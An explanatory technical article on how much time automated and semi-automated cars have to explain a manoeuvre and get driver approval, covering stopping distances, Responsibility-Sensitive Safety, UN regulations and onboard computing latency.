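# Timing and explanation requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles, and driver approval of time-critical decisions

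## What does it mean for a car to explain a decision and ask the driver to approve it?

Many cars can steer and control their own speed for long stretches of road, and some can also change lanes. Such a car has to make decisions that the driver used to make, such as whether to overtake. Its designers can let it act at once, or they can have it tell the driver what it is about to do and why, and wait for the driver to agree before it starts the manoeuvre. The second design leaves the decision with a person, but explanation and approval take time, and sometimes there is very little time on the road.

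For example, a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, with its steering and speed under automatic control, when its sensors detect a lorry 200 m ahead doing 80 km/h. The dashboard shows a message such as "slower lorry ahead, change lane?" The driver checks the mirror, sees an empty lane and presses a button, and the car moves over. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the car would have reached the lorry in about 18 seconds. If the driver had ignored the message, the car would have slowed down and followed the lorry, and the journey would have taken longer.

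If the obstacle is a broken-down van instead of the lorry, standing still in the lane and first visible at 100 m, the gap closes at the full 120 km/h and is gone in 3 seconds. In *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of dialogue on forty people in a driving simulator. The system displayed a message about slow traffic for 4 seconds, then a request for a decision for up to 6 more. With those timings, the car would hit the van before the request appeared. Even with a faster dialogue, a car that may not act without a yes carries on as before if the driver says nothing, which is harmless behind a lorry but means a crash here.

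The 18 seconds and the 3 seconds are times to collision. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, assuming that nobody changes speed or direction. It overstates the time for explanation and approval, because the manoeuvre itself takes time and distance. A more useful measure is the available time, which runs from detection of the hazard to the last moment at which a given manoeuvre would still avoid the collision. Hard braking from 120 km/h takes roughly 70 m on a dry road, so the car must start braking within about a second to stop short of the van. The available time for steering round the van may be different. The computing, the explanation and the driver's answer must all fit within the available time.

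Rule-makers sometimes measure urgency by the braking required rather than the time available. UNECE is the United Nations commission that sets many countries' vehicle standards. Its driver-assistance rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), treats a collision risk as imminent when braking more gently than 5 m/s² cannot avoid it. The van meets that definition as soon as it comes into view, because stopping in 100 m requires about 5.6 m/s². Slowing to the lorry's speed requires only about 0.3 m/s², well below the threshold.

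### Who watches the road

The value of a driver's approval depends on what the driver was doing when the car asked for it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, provides the usual vocabulary for this by sorting driving features into six levels. The level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can operate at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another.

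At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 a system controls either the steering or the speed, and at level 2 it controls both, while the driver watches the road and the system and steps in when necessary. A level 2 system is a driver assistance system, which is mostly what people mean by "semi-autonomous". From level 3 upwards the system is an automated driving system, which does all the driving within stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. Nobody has to supervise it, but at level 3 somebody must stay ready to resume driving when the system signals them to, which is called a takeover request. At level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself if something fails, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. Level 5 is level 4 without the restriction to stated conditions.

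SAE International describes these roles in technical terms and leaves the legal roles to others. UNECE keeps the driver responsible at level 2, whether the driver or the system started the manoeuvre.

A request for approval therefore reaches people in different states. At level 2, the driver should already have situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. But SAE defines roles by what the design expects, so a driver who has stopped looking at the road is still the driver. UNECE acknowledges that drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely the better it works, and that driver monitoring picks up physical signs of inattention but cannot directly assess a wandering mind. At level 3, the person may be reading, and has to look up and take in the traffic before they can meaningfully approve anything. At level 4, there's no reason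 to expect anyone in the car to be able to judge the proposal, and approval becomes closer to a passenger's preference about the ride.

Muslim and colleagues simulated a level 3 system. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) simulated a level 4 car that asked 32 participants for permission. The researchers told the participants never to take over the driving. The UN rule on such proposals applies to level 2 systems, so findings about people who had no duty to watch the road may not carry over to drivers who have one.

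A car's SAE level describes who is driving in general, but not who makes a particular decision. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking from its levels because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A car can therefore brake hard without asking anyone, even though its driver is in charge of everything else. UNECE requires an emergency braking system on every vehicle that has the driver assistance it regulates, and forbids the assistance from switching the emergency braking off while it is active.

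### What the driver's silence means

An older scale describes who does what in a particular decision. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which is about remotely controlled underwater vehicles, sets out ten ways in which a person and a computer can divide a decision. Later writers mostly use a shorter wording that Sheridan published in 1992, which *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces. The steps of this scale are also called "levels", but they are unrelated to SAE's. At step 1 the computer gives no help. At steps 2 to 4 it offers options, narrows them down or recommends one, and the person still has to carry it out. At the higher steps the car itself performs the manoeuvre, and four arrangements are enough to describe these cases.

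| Arrangement | Step on the scale | What the system does | What the driver's silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5 | Proposes a manoeuvre and carries it out only if the driver agrees | No |
| Veto | 6 | Announces a manoeuvre and carries it out unless the driver objects in time | Yes |
| Notice | 6.5 and 7 | Tells the driver about the manoeuvre and carries it out without waiting for an answer | Nothing, since there was no question |
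| Silent action | 8 to 10 | Carries out the manoeuvre and need not tell the driver | Nothing, and the driver may not know of any decision |

Muslim and colleagues built approval and veto versions of the same manoeuvre. A simulated car travelling at 60 km/h came up behind a queue moving at 20 km/h and slowed to match it. Traffic in the next lane was flowing, with cars 10 seconds apart. In both versions the driver had 6 seconds to press a button. In the approval version, pressing the button started the overtaking, and the car stayed in the queue if the driver did nothing. In the veto version, pressing the button cancelled the overtaking, and the car moved into the next lane if the driver did nothing. A driver who has dozed off therefore loses some time in the approval version, while in the veto version the car changes lane without anyone having looked.

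Approval and veto are easy to confuse, even in the research literature. Du and colleagues asked participants to give or refuse permission aloud, and the car did not act if they refused. But in their hypotheses, they describe this condition as a restricted time to veto before the car goes ahead, which is the opposite default because the car acts unless the driver objects.

Approval is also weaker than a command, because the UNECE rule forbids the system to start an approved manoeuvre if the target lane is obstructed or the reason for the manoeuvre no longer applies. If the lorry turns off at an exit while the driver is reaching for the button, the system must not start the lane change.

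Inagaki (2017) places step 6.5, a later addition, between veto and step 7. At step 6.5 the system tells the human what it is going to do, then acts automatically. At step 7 it acts first and must then inform the human. Both count as notice here because the system does not wait for a reply in either case. A driver who has notice can still brake or steer, and UNECE requires that the driver of a level 2 system can override it at any time. Early notice may therefore feel much like a veto to an alert driver, but half a second's warning does not.

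Writers on automation disagree about where on this scale the human stops being in charge. In the 2003 chapter, Inagaki draws the line directly above approval, saying that systems from step 6 upwards break the principle that the human must keep final authority. Muslim and colleagues call step 6 the borderline but still count it as human-centred design. They disagree about whether a chance to object amounts to control, which surely depends on how long the driver has to object. An attentive driver on a quiet road has a real say with six seconds but not with one, and a veto offered in front of the van would give the driver only nominal control.

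Inagaki also doubts that the human should always have the final say, and the main example is an engine failure during an aircraft's take-off run. The pilot has 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide whether to abort and begin to stop. Inagaki modelled the choice mathematically, allowing for false alarms, for pilots who misread or hesitate, and for the different costs of wrong and late decisions. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below the speed above which it can no longer stop safely. The computer should decide when the aircraft is very close to that speed and the pilot may hesitate. In between, it depends on the situation, so the right arrangement can change within seconds during a single take-off. This may be because, as the engineer William Rouse put it in a remark Inagaki quotes, people need help most when they have the least attention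 to spare for dealing with the helper.

Inagaki reports some similar evidence from computer simulations of an emergency procedure in a nuclear power plant, which compared approval (step 5), veto (step 6) and step 7. Veto gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, and step 7 gave the lowest mental workload for the operator. Approval was best on neither measure. However, the simulations modelled trained operators working through a fixed procedure, and Inagaki warns that car drivers are often untrained and may not know their car's automation well.

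Sheridan (2014) returned to the question much later in *Automation as alien*, a magazine article for air traffic controllers and pilots. Sheridan suggests that where a person must act within a well-defined time window, the automation "had better take control", if only to "buy time" for the person to recover. On the motorway, this would mean that the car brakes for the van at once and leaves the question of how to get round it until the car has slowed down. Sheridan does not claim to know how long the automation should wait before taking control, or whether designers can define such situations well enough.

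### What the explanation is for

So far the explanation has been a few words attached to a request, but explanations can also serve other purposes, which have different timing requirements. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) treats an explanation as a combination of the traffic situation, the action, the cause of the action and the moment of delivery. Counting the moment of delivery as part of an explanation is unusual, but it makes sense for a moving car. "Slower lorry ahead" is useful to a driver who is about to decide on a lane change, but of little use for that decision once the car has changed lane.

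In the lorry scene, the explanation lets the driver judge a proposal. To do that, it needs to name something the driver can look for through the windscreen and pair it with the proposed action, as in "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?", one of the messages that Du and colleagues used. The driver can then check whether the hazard justifies the action. The explanation also has to arrive early enough to leave time for the check, the answer and the manoeuvre. Du and colleagues left 7 seconds between the explanation and the request for permission, more than twice the time it takes to reach the van.

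An explanation can also prepare the driver for what the car will do. In another condition of the same experiment, the car gave the message "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." 7 seconds before it acted, and the driver did not have to reply. Such messages are meant to prevent what aviation researchers call automation surprises, when operators are left wondering what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. In an example from Inagaki, a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, is following car A when car C cuts in between them. The driver assumes that the system has detected car C and leaves the braking to it. If the system is still following car A, the driver's car may run into car C. A display showing which vehicle the system is following would let the driver know to brake, provided it appeared while braking could still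 help. An explanation that only prepares the driver can come later than one that asks for approval, because it doesn't have to leave time for the driver to answer.

The remaining purpose of an explanation is to account for an action afterwards. Du and colleagues also included this kind of explanation. Their car gave the message "Emergency vehicle on shoulder, changed lanes." within a second of acting. An account can also come later, and it can go to people outside the car. Atakishiyev and colleagues mention records of actions and their explanations that investigators could examine after a trip, and list traffic police and emergency responders among those who might need to know why a car behaved as it did. Because nobody has to read such a record before the car acts, it can be far longer and more detailed than anything a driver could read at 120 km/h.

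## How much time does a vehicle have to avoid a collision?

A car that has to stop for an obstacle covers ground in two stages. It first travels on at its old speed until the brakes take hold, and then it slows down until it stands still. The total is the stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the stopping distance in metres, v is the car's speed in metres per second when the obstacle comes into view, and t is the delay in seconds before braking. The deceleration, a, is the speed in metres per second that the car loses each second while braking. The first term is speed multiplied by time. The second is the braking distance. A car that brakes steadily from v to zero takes v/a seconds and averages half its original speed, so it covers v/2 × v/a. Because v is squared, doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

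Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) detects a stationary obstacle 120 m ahead and can brake at 7 m/s². This is hard braking on a dry road, slightly below the 7.5 m/s² that *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses as the maximum. The braking distance is 27.8²/14, or about 55 m. The available time for braking is therefore about 2.3 seconds, which is how long the car takes to cover the other 65 m before it must start to brake.

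Time to collision gives the same result. At 27.8 m/s the car would reach the obstacle in 4.3 seconds, and braking has to start v/(2a), or 2.0 seconds, before that, which leaves 2.3 seconds. If D is the distance at which the car detects the obstacle, the available time is D/v − v/(2a). Higher speed reduces this time because it shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With the same view, the same car would have 3.8 seconds at 80 km/h and only 0.7 seconds at 130 km/h.

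The table shows the effects of different delays at 100 km/h. A computer might take about 0.2 seconds to respond, an alert driver about 1.5 seconds, and a quick question and answer about 5 seconds.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 5.6 m | Stops 59 m short of the obstacle |
| 1.5 s | 42 m | Stops 23 m short |
| 2.5 s | 69 m | Hits the obstacle at 29 km/h |
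| 3 s | 83 m | Hits it at 58 km/h |
| 5 s | 139 m | Hits it at 100 km/h, before braking begins |

The impact speeds come from √(v² − 2a·s), where s is the distance left when braking starts. They rise steeply at first as braking is delayed. A car that brakes a tenth of a second too late hits the obstacle at 22 km/h, and one that brakes half a second too late hits it at 50 km/h. Braking late cuts off the last few metres of the stop. The car would have lost most of its speed there, because it spends longer on each metre when it is moving slowly.

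### How far ahead the car can see

The 120 m in the example is generous by legal standards. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive vehicles on motorways and similar roads. It requires a system that drives at up to 100 km/h to detect things at least 90 m ahead. This distance is based on braking at 5 m/s², which takes 77 m from that speed and leaves 13 m, or just under half a second. At 130 km/h the required range is 150 m, which leaves about the same time. A system that only just met the requirement could stop for a stationary car in its lane only if it started braking almost as soon as it detected the car. With the harder braking of the main example, a 90 m detection range would give 1.3 seconds instead of 2.3.

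Real brakes also take time to build up force. In one of its models of a careful human driver, the United Nations allows 0.6 seconds for braking to reach full strength. A steady build-up over 0.6 seconds adds about as much stopping distance as a 0.3-second delay, which is 8 m at 100 km/h. This reduces the 2.3 seconds to about 2.0.

Situations as tight as this are rare in ordinary traffic. Bansal and colleagues examined 24 recordings of real driving, in which people had labelled 27,973 objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and road signs. They found 952 objects that could have collided with the car within the time it needed to stop if both had moved in the worst physically possible way, but none that would have if both had carried on as they were. Recorded driving therefore contains very little evidence about how a system behaves in the last two seconds before a collision, and Bansal and colleagues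 conclude that researchers need artificial scenes to study them.

### Braking or steering

A car can also steer around an obstacle. If it accelerates sideways at a steady rate a_lat, it takes √(2y/a_lat) seconds to move y metres sideways. To clear a stationary car directly ahead, it has to shift by about 2 m, which takes 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², a rate that a dry road allows.

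This formula doesn't include the car's forward speed, so the last moment to steer is about 0.9 seconds before impact at any speed. The last moment to brake is v/(2a) before impact, which is earlier at higher speeds. At 30 km/h, the last moment to brake is 0.6 seconds before impact, so a driver who is too late to steer around the obstacle can still stop. The two moments coincide at about 45 km/h. At 100 km/h, the last moment to brake is 2.0 seconds before impact, and for the next 1.1 seconds the car can still avoid the obstacle by steering. In the main example, the available time is 2.3 seconds for braking and 3.4 seconds for steering.

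Those 1.1 seconds are not spare time. When the car draws level with the obstacle, it is still moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s, and straightening up at the same rate takes it another 2 m sideways. The whole manoeuvre shifts the car by 4 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane, so the next lane has to be free. Steering and braking also share the tyres' limited grip, so a car that swerves hard cannot brake hard at the same time.

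A failed swerve is also worse than failed braking. If the car waits until the last moment to steer and the next lane turns out to be occupied, it is 25 m from the obstacle and will still hit it at 74 km/h even if it brakes. If it had braked a second earlier, it would have almost stopped by the time it hit.

For reasons like these, United Nations Regulation 157 allows a system to cross a lane marking in an emergency only if its sensors cover the front, side and rear well enough to judge the risk. The swerve must be at least as safe as braking, both for the people in the car and for other road users, and it must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard. The system must also aim to avoid such a swerve if the danger was within its detection range before it became imminent. It should therefore brake in time for a stationary obstacle detected at 120 m, so the relevant figure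 is the 2.3 seconds.

### Keeping a safe distance from the car in front

When the obstacle is a moving car instead of a stationary object, the vehicle behind needs a gap that leaves enough time to avoid a collision if that car suddenly brakes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) gave a way to calculate this gap that engineers now use widely. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, should take care where visibility is limited, and should avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another.

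The first of these rules leads to a minimum following distance. With simpler letters than the original, it is:

d = v·ρ + ½·c·ρ² + (v + c·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rear car's response time is ρ (rho), during which it might accelerate at a rate of at most c. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B, which is higher than b. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

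As an example, suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h, with c = 2, b = 7 and B = 8 m/s². The values of c, b and B are illustrative, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

| Term | What it stands for | ρ = 0.2 s | ρ = 1.5 s | ρ = 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v·ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its old speed while responding | 5.6 m | 41.7 m | 138.9 m |
| ½·c·ρ² | Extra distance if it is speeding up meanwhile | 0.0 m | 2.2 m | 25.0 m |
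| (v + c·ρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance from the higher speed | 56.7 m | 67.7 m | 101.9 m |
| − w²/(2B) | The front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use | −48.2 m | −48.2 m | −48.2 m |
| Total | Minimum distance | 14.1 m | 63.4 m | 217.6 m |

If the front car is stationary and the rear car isn't speeding up, the second and fourth terms are zero, leaving only the stopping distance from the beginning of this section.

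The formula allows the car to do anything during ρ, such as compute or ask the driver a question. But if the car must wait for the driver's answer before braking, ρ includes the driver's thinking time, and the car has to keep a longer distance. With a response time of 5 seconds, it would have to stay 218 m behind the car in front, and on a busy motorway other drivers would soon fill a gap of that size.

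Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which keeps to the rule never hits the car in front. They first work out when the gap is smallest. The rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so once their speeds are equal, the rear car is faster from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the beginning or the end, and the formula ensures that some space is left at the end. The rest of the proof goes step by step through time. Before any collision, the gap would have to fall below the minimum, and each time that happens the rear car brakes, which restores the gap or stops the car before it hits anything.

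When a car meets an oncoming car in the same lane, the other car's braking distance no longer reduces the gap needed, because both cars use up the space between them as they brake. The minimum distance is then the sum of their stopping distances. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal proofs for both directions of travel.

### What the guarantee depends on

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that a car will not cause a collision, and only under certain assumptions. Other cars can still hit it, since a car in the middle lane of a motorway with traffic on all sides cannot stop the others from driving into it. The assumptions are that the front car does not brake harder than B, that the rear car can respond within ρ and brake at b, and that the rear car's computers and brakes work. The rear car must also measure the speeds and the distance well enough, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues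 deal with sensing errors in a separate part of their design.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, points out that nobody can ensure future safety without making assumptions about how other vehicles behave. The model is attractive because it replaces a question about the future with a condition that the car's computer can check many times a second from present speeds and distances.

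The model's assumptions may not be true on a particular road at a particular moment. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that this is a problem for the model because the car needs at least some information about its own condition, the condition of the car in front, the shape of the road and the surroundings. All of these vary, and the car's information about most of them is uncertain. If worn tyres or a wet patch reduce the rear car's braking from 7 to 4 m/s² while the front car, on better tyres, can still brake at 8, the minimum distance with a response time of 0.2 seconds rises from 14 m to 57 m. A car that hasn't detected the wet patch will still keep a distance of 14 m.

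Assuming the worst case would solve this problem but make the car too cautious to be useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see the same difficulty in the choice of B. If the rear car allows for arbitrarily hard braking by the front car, it has to treat that car as already stationary, and the minimum distance rises from 14 m to 62 m. If it assumes a moderate value, the guarantee fails whenever the front car slows faster than that, for example because it has hit something. The minimum distance, like every available time in this section, is only as reliable as the estimate of the grip and the brakes, though I would not count this as a mistake in the mathematics.

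### When another vehicle cuts in

A careful driver can keep a safe distance and still lose it in a moment, because someone moves into the gap. Regulation 157 states how much of this an automated system has to cope with. The system must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided that the time to collision at the moment of intrusion satisfies:

time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

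Here v_rel is the difference between the two speeds. The moment of intrusion is when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Two further conditions are that the other vehicle keeps its forward speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the intrusion.

The stopping formula also applies when the car must avoid a vehicle that keeps its speed, but the car only has to lose the difference in speed, v_rel. With a delay t and braking a, the gap shrinks by v_rel·t + v_rel²/(2a) before the speeds match. Dividing by v_rel converts that distance to a time, t + v_rel/(2a). The United Nations has in effect set a at 6 m/s² and t at 0.35 seconds.

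If a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h cuts in front of a car travelling at 100 km/h, the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m. If the other vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.28 seconds, or 14 m. Below the threshold, the system is not absolutely required to avoid the collision, but it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy.

The 4.5 m gap is much shorter than the minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is 31 m for the same two speeds and a response time of 0.2 seconds. The distances differ because the formula in Regulation 157 assumes that the vehicle keeps its speed after cutting in, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for it to brake hard. At gaps between 4.5 m and 31 m, the car can avoid a vehicle that keeps its speed but may hit one that brakes hard at once.

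An annex to Regulation 157 comes closer to the Mobileye model. It offers two models of a competent driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. One of them uses a safe distance with almost the same terms as Mobileye's, but leaves out the possibility that the rear car speeds up. This model calculates the distance once with comfortable braking and once with the hardest braking. As the gap shrinks from the larger distance towards the smaller, the modelled driver brakes progressively harder. This early, gentle braking gains time before anyone knows whether there will be an emergency.

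### Slippery roads and hidden pedestrians

The deceleration a is smaller on a slippery road because it cannot exceed the friction coefficient between tyre and road multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) gives friction coefficients of 0.8 to 1 for dry asphalt, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow and 0.05 to 0.3 for ice. The main example's deceleration of 7 m/s² requires a coefficient of about 0.7, which a wet road only just provides. If the car can decelerate at only 5 m/s², the available time falls from 2.3 seconds to 1.5.

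On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car needs 131 m to stop from 100 km/h. The obstacle is 120 m away, so the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes at the moment of detection. To have 2.3 seconds before it must brake, it would have to be travelling at about 74 km/h. Regulation 157 requires a system to lower its maximum speed to suit the actual grip and visibility.

In theory, snow affects steering less than braking. The time needed to brake is inversely proportional to grip, while the time needed to steer is inversely proportional only to the square root of grip. But a car that swerves on snow can easily slide, and the driver or the system then has no control over where it goes.

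A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van also shortens the available time, by reducing D. Suppose the pedestrian appears 20 m ahead. A car at 50 km/h needs 14 m to brake and has less than half a second before it must start. A car that had already slowed to 30 km/h before the pedestrian appeared needs 5 m and has 1.8 seconds.

Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, increased the delay in a simulated car's commands until it crashed. Even at 25 km/h, the longest delay without a crash was 0.16 seconds when a hazard emerged from hiding 3.9 m ahead. The limit was 0.62 seconds when the car was following 10 m behind another at 20 km/h and the front car suddenly braked.

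The time a car has to avoid a pedestrian depends on assumptions about how the pedestrian will move, and a pedestrian who does something else can reduce that time to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a car will drive far too defensively if it assumes that something is about to rush out of every hidden spot at the worst possible speed. They also make assumptions about visible pedestrians. For someone standing in a residential street, they allow half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s² and then braking at the same rate, a total movement of half a metre. For someone waiting at a red light beside a crossing, they let the car assume that the person will stay on the pavement.

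### A slower lorry at 250 m

Most decisions on a motorway are much less urgent. If the same car, still at 100 km/h, detects a lorry 250 m ahead doing 80 km/h, the gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s, so the time to collision is 45 seconds. The car should stay at least about 44 m behind the lorry, the distance the lorry covers in two seconds. It will reach that limit in about 37 seconds, after closing 206 m of the gap.

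A car that slows gently, at 1 m/s², must start about 3 seconds earlier to match the obstacle's speed by the time the gap is 44 m. If the limit is instead the 31 m minimum from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the car has 39 seconds. By either measure, the car has about fifteen times as long as in the main example, although its speed is the same, because the obstacle is moving away at 80 km/h and the sensors detect it from twice as far.

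However, the 37-second estimate holds only while the lorry keeps its speed. If the lorry brakes at 5 m/s² just as the car detects it, it stops after 49 m, which is 299 m from the car's position at detection. The car then has about 8.8 seconds from detection before it must brake at 7 m/s². If the lorry brakes equally hard once the car is following 44 m behind it at 80 km/h, the car has 2.6 seconds. A system that has asked its driver a question must therefore keep measuring the gap while it waits, and must be able to brake before the driver answers.

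## How quickly must the vehicle's own computers respond?

A self-driving car needs time to notice a hazard, decide what to do and apply the brakes. This delay, called latency, uses up part of the available time before any explanation can reach the driver. The previous section allowed 0.2 seconds for a computer to respond, but some research vehicles take several times as long.

### From the camera to the brakes

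Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. A camera, which might take 30 pictures a second, records the pedestrian, and a lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser pulses, detects them on its next sweep. The computer cleans up and aligns the raw data. Perception software then finds the objects in it, while localisation software works out where the car is. Tracking links the detections from successive frames to work out the pedestrian's speed and direction, and prediction extends that movement a few seconds into the future. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, control turns them into steering and braking commands, and the brakes build up pressure.

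In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) timed the middle of this chain on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. They left out the sensors and the brakes, so the table below adds estimates for both ends. The vehicle's lidar made ten sweeps a second, so a new event waits up to 100 ms for the next sweep. Autoware's control stage runs every 30 ms, according to Yano and Azumi's *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer Brembo gives figures of 100 ms for its new electronic brakes and 180 ms for conventional ones, as reported in BriefGlance's *Brembo's Sensify Brakes Go Live, Redefining Automotive Safety* (2026).

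| Stage | Delay | Of which moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next lidar sweep | 0–100 ms | |
| Preparing the sensor data | 91 ms | 76 ms |
| Localisation | 31 ms | 12 ms |
| Perception, including tracking | 281 ms | 169 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 112 ms |
| Waiting for the next control cycle | 0–30 ms | |
| Response of the brakes | 100–180 ms | |
| Total | 622–832 ms | 369 ms |

The average times for the four computing stages add up to 522 ms. Localisation and perception run in parallel in Autoware, so the true total may be about 30 ms shorter. At 100 km/h the car travels 17 to 23 m during the whole delay. In the previous section's main example, with a stationary obstacle 120 m ahead, the delay would leave about 1.5 of the 2.3 seconds.

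Most of the computing time goes on moving data between Autoware's many separate programs, because the computer has to pack, copy and unpack each message they send. The planning step takes 119 ms, of which planning itself takes only about 7 ms. He and Shi wrote a faster method in which the programs share memory. They installed it only for localisation, which then produced 9.5 results a second instead of 7.5. They estimate that using it everywhere would cut the average from 522 to 290 ms.

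On the small, slow vehicles in *On Designing Computing Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), planning also accounted for only about 1% of the total delay, while understanding the scene took 120 ms. In both systems, most of the delay comes from detecting what is on the road and passing the results along, rather than from choosing a manoeuvre.

*Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models the gradual build-up of braking force as da/dt = (a_cmd − a)/τ, where a is the actual deceleration, a_cmd is the deceleration the computer requested and τ (tau) is a constant. Deceleration rises quickly at first and then more slowly, reaching 63% of the requested value after τ seconds. A car at speed v travels about v·τ further than it would with instant brakes. If τ is 0.1 seconds, that is 2.8 m at 100 km/h.

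### Waiting for the next cycle

Part of the delay is pure waiting. Liu and colleagues, whose *COLA* study examined level 4 driving software, divide the reaction time into three parts:

reaction time = t_sensor + t_module + t_bubble

Here t_sensor is the wait until a sensor next records the scene, t_module is the computing time of all the stages, and t_bubble is the time data spends waiting between stages.

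A stage that runs at a fixed rate creates such bubbles because new data must wait for the next run. If the stage runs every 100 ms, the data waits up to 100 ms, or 50 ms on average. Autoware's tracking runs every 100 ms, as does the lidar, and the control stage runs every 30 ms. If their three clocks are not synchronised, the waits add up to as much as 230 ms, or 115 ms on average. He and Shi's figure for perception probably includes the wait for tracking.

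Starting each stage as soon as its data arrives would avoid these waits, but designers often use timers so that the next stage receives input at the rate it needs, regardless of when the original data came in (*Multi-Deadline DAG Scheduling Model for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). Liu and colleagues give another reason from Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Its cameras deliver 20 to 30 pictures a second and its lidar 10 sweeps, and a fusion stage combines the results. Planning takes around 100 ms. If fusion passed on every result immediately, the results would queue up and the planner would always be working on old ones. Apollo therefore runs fusion ten times a second, which means that information about objects only the cameras have seen reaches the planner later than necessary.

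Software that cannot keep up with its sensors has to skip data. In *ADPerf* (2025), Autoware's obstacle detection took 128 ms on average in simulated traffic and dropped 6.8% of the lidar sweeps. If a pedestrian first appears in a dropped sweep, the software has to wait for the next one to detect them.

A vehicle's computer can spend far longer waiting for data than computing. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) installed several neural networks for driving in a full-size electric van. One network, LTF, needed only 0.06 seconds to compute a plan from three camera pictures. But the plan was typically ready 0.77 seconds after the camera took the oldest picture, because the computer spent 0.63 seconds waiting for the last one to arrive. Another network, DriveVA, computed for 1.03 seconds and delivered its plan after 1.50 seconds. By the time the van was following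 a DriveVA plan, the picture it was based on was typically 2.26 seconds old. A developer who quotes only a network's computing time can therefore understate the latency by a factor of ten.

### Why the slowest responses matter more than the average

In tests by Liu and colleagues, Apollo took 74 ms on average to turn sensor data into a driving command, and 203 ms in the worst case. The vehicle in He and Shi's study averaged 522 ms, and the slowest times for its four stages add up to 1,418 ms. A single response would take that long only if every stage ran at its slowest. At 100 km/h, the vehicle would travel 39 m in that time, compared with 14 m in the average response time.

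A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if one in a thousand is slow, 36 are slow every hour. Liu and colleagues found that the delay grows with traffic. With more relevant obstacles around the car, prediction took up to 1.5 times as long and planning up to 1.8 times. The computer is therefore slowest on crowded streets, where gaps are short and it has the least time to respond. This makes slow decisions a greater concern than if they came at random, because they would then seldom coincide with emergencies, which are rare.

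Responses also slow down when programs compete for the same hardware. In Apollo, copying data to the graphics processor usually took about half a millisecond, but 19 ms in the worst case. In Huang and colleagues' van, one network's typical computing time rose from 0.63 to 1.33 seconds when all of the van's usual software was running. It fell back to 0.74 seconds when the researchers closed an added camera's software and the display tools, which only showed people what the system was doing. Producing explanations on the computer that drives a car could slow the driving software in the same way.

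How much delay is safe depends on the scene. Besides the two limits in the previous section (0.16 seconds for a hidden hazard and 0.62 seconds behind another car at 20 km/h), Liu and colleagues measured two more. The limit was 0.41 seconds for a car following 10 m behind another at 35 km/h, and 0.24 seconds for a car doing 25 km/h when another vehicle cut in 4.7 m ahead. Apollo's average of 74 ms is fast enough for all four scenes, but its worst case of 203 ms is too slow only for the hidden hazard.

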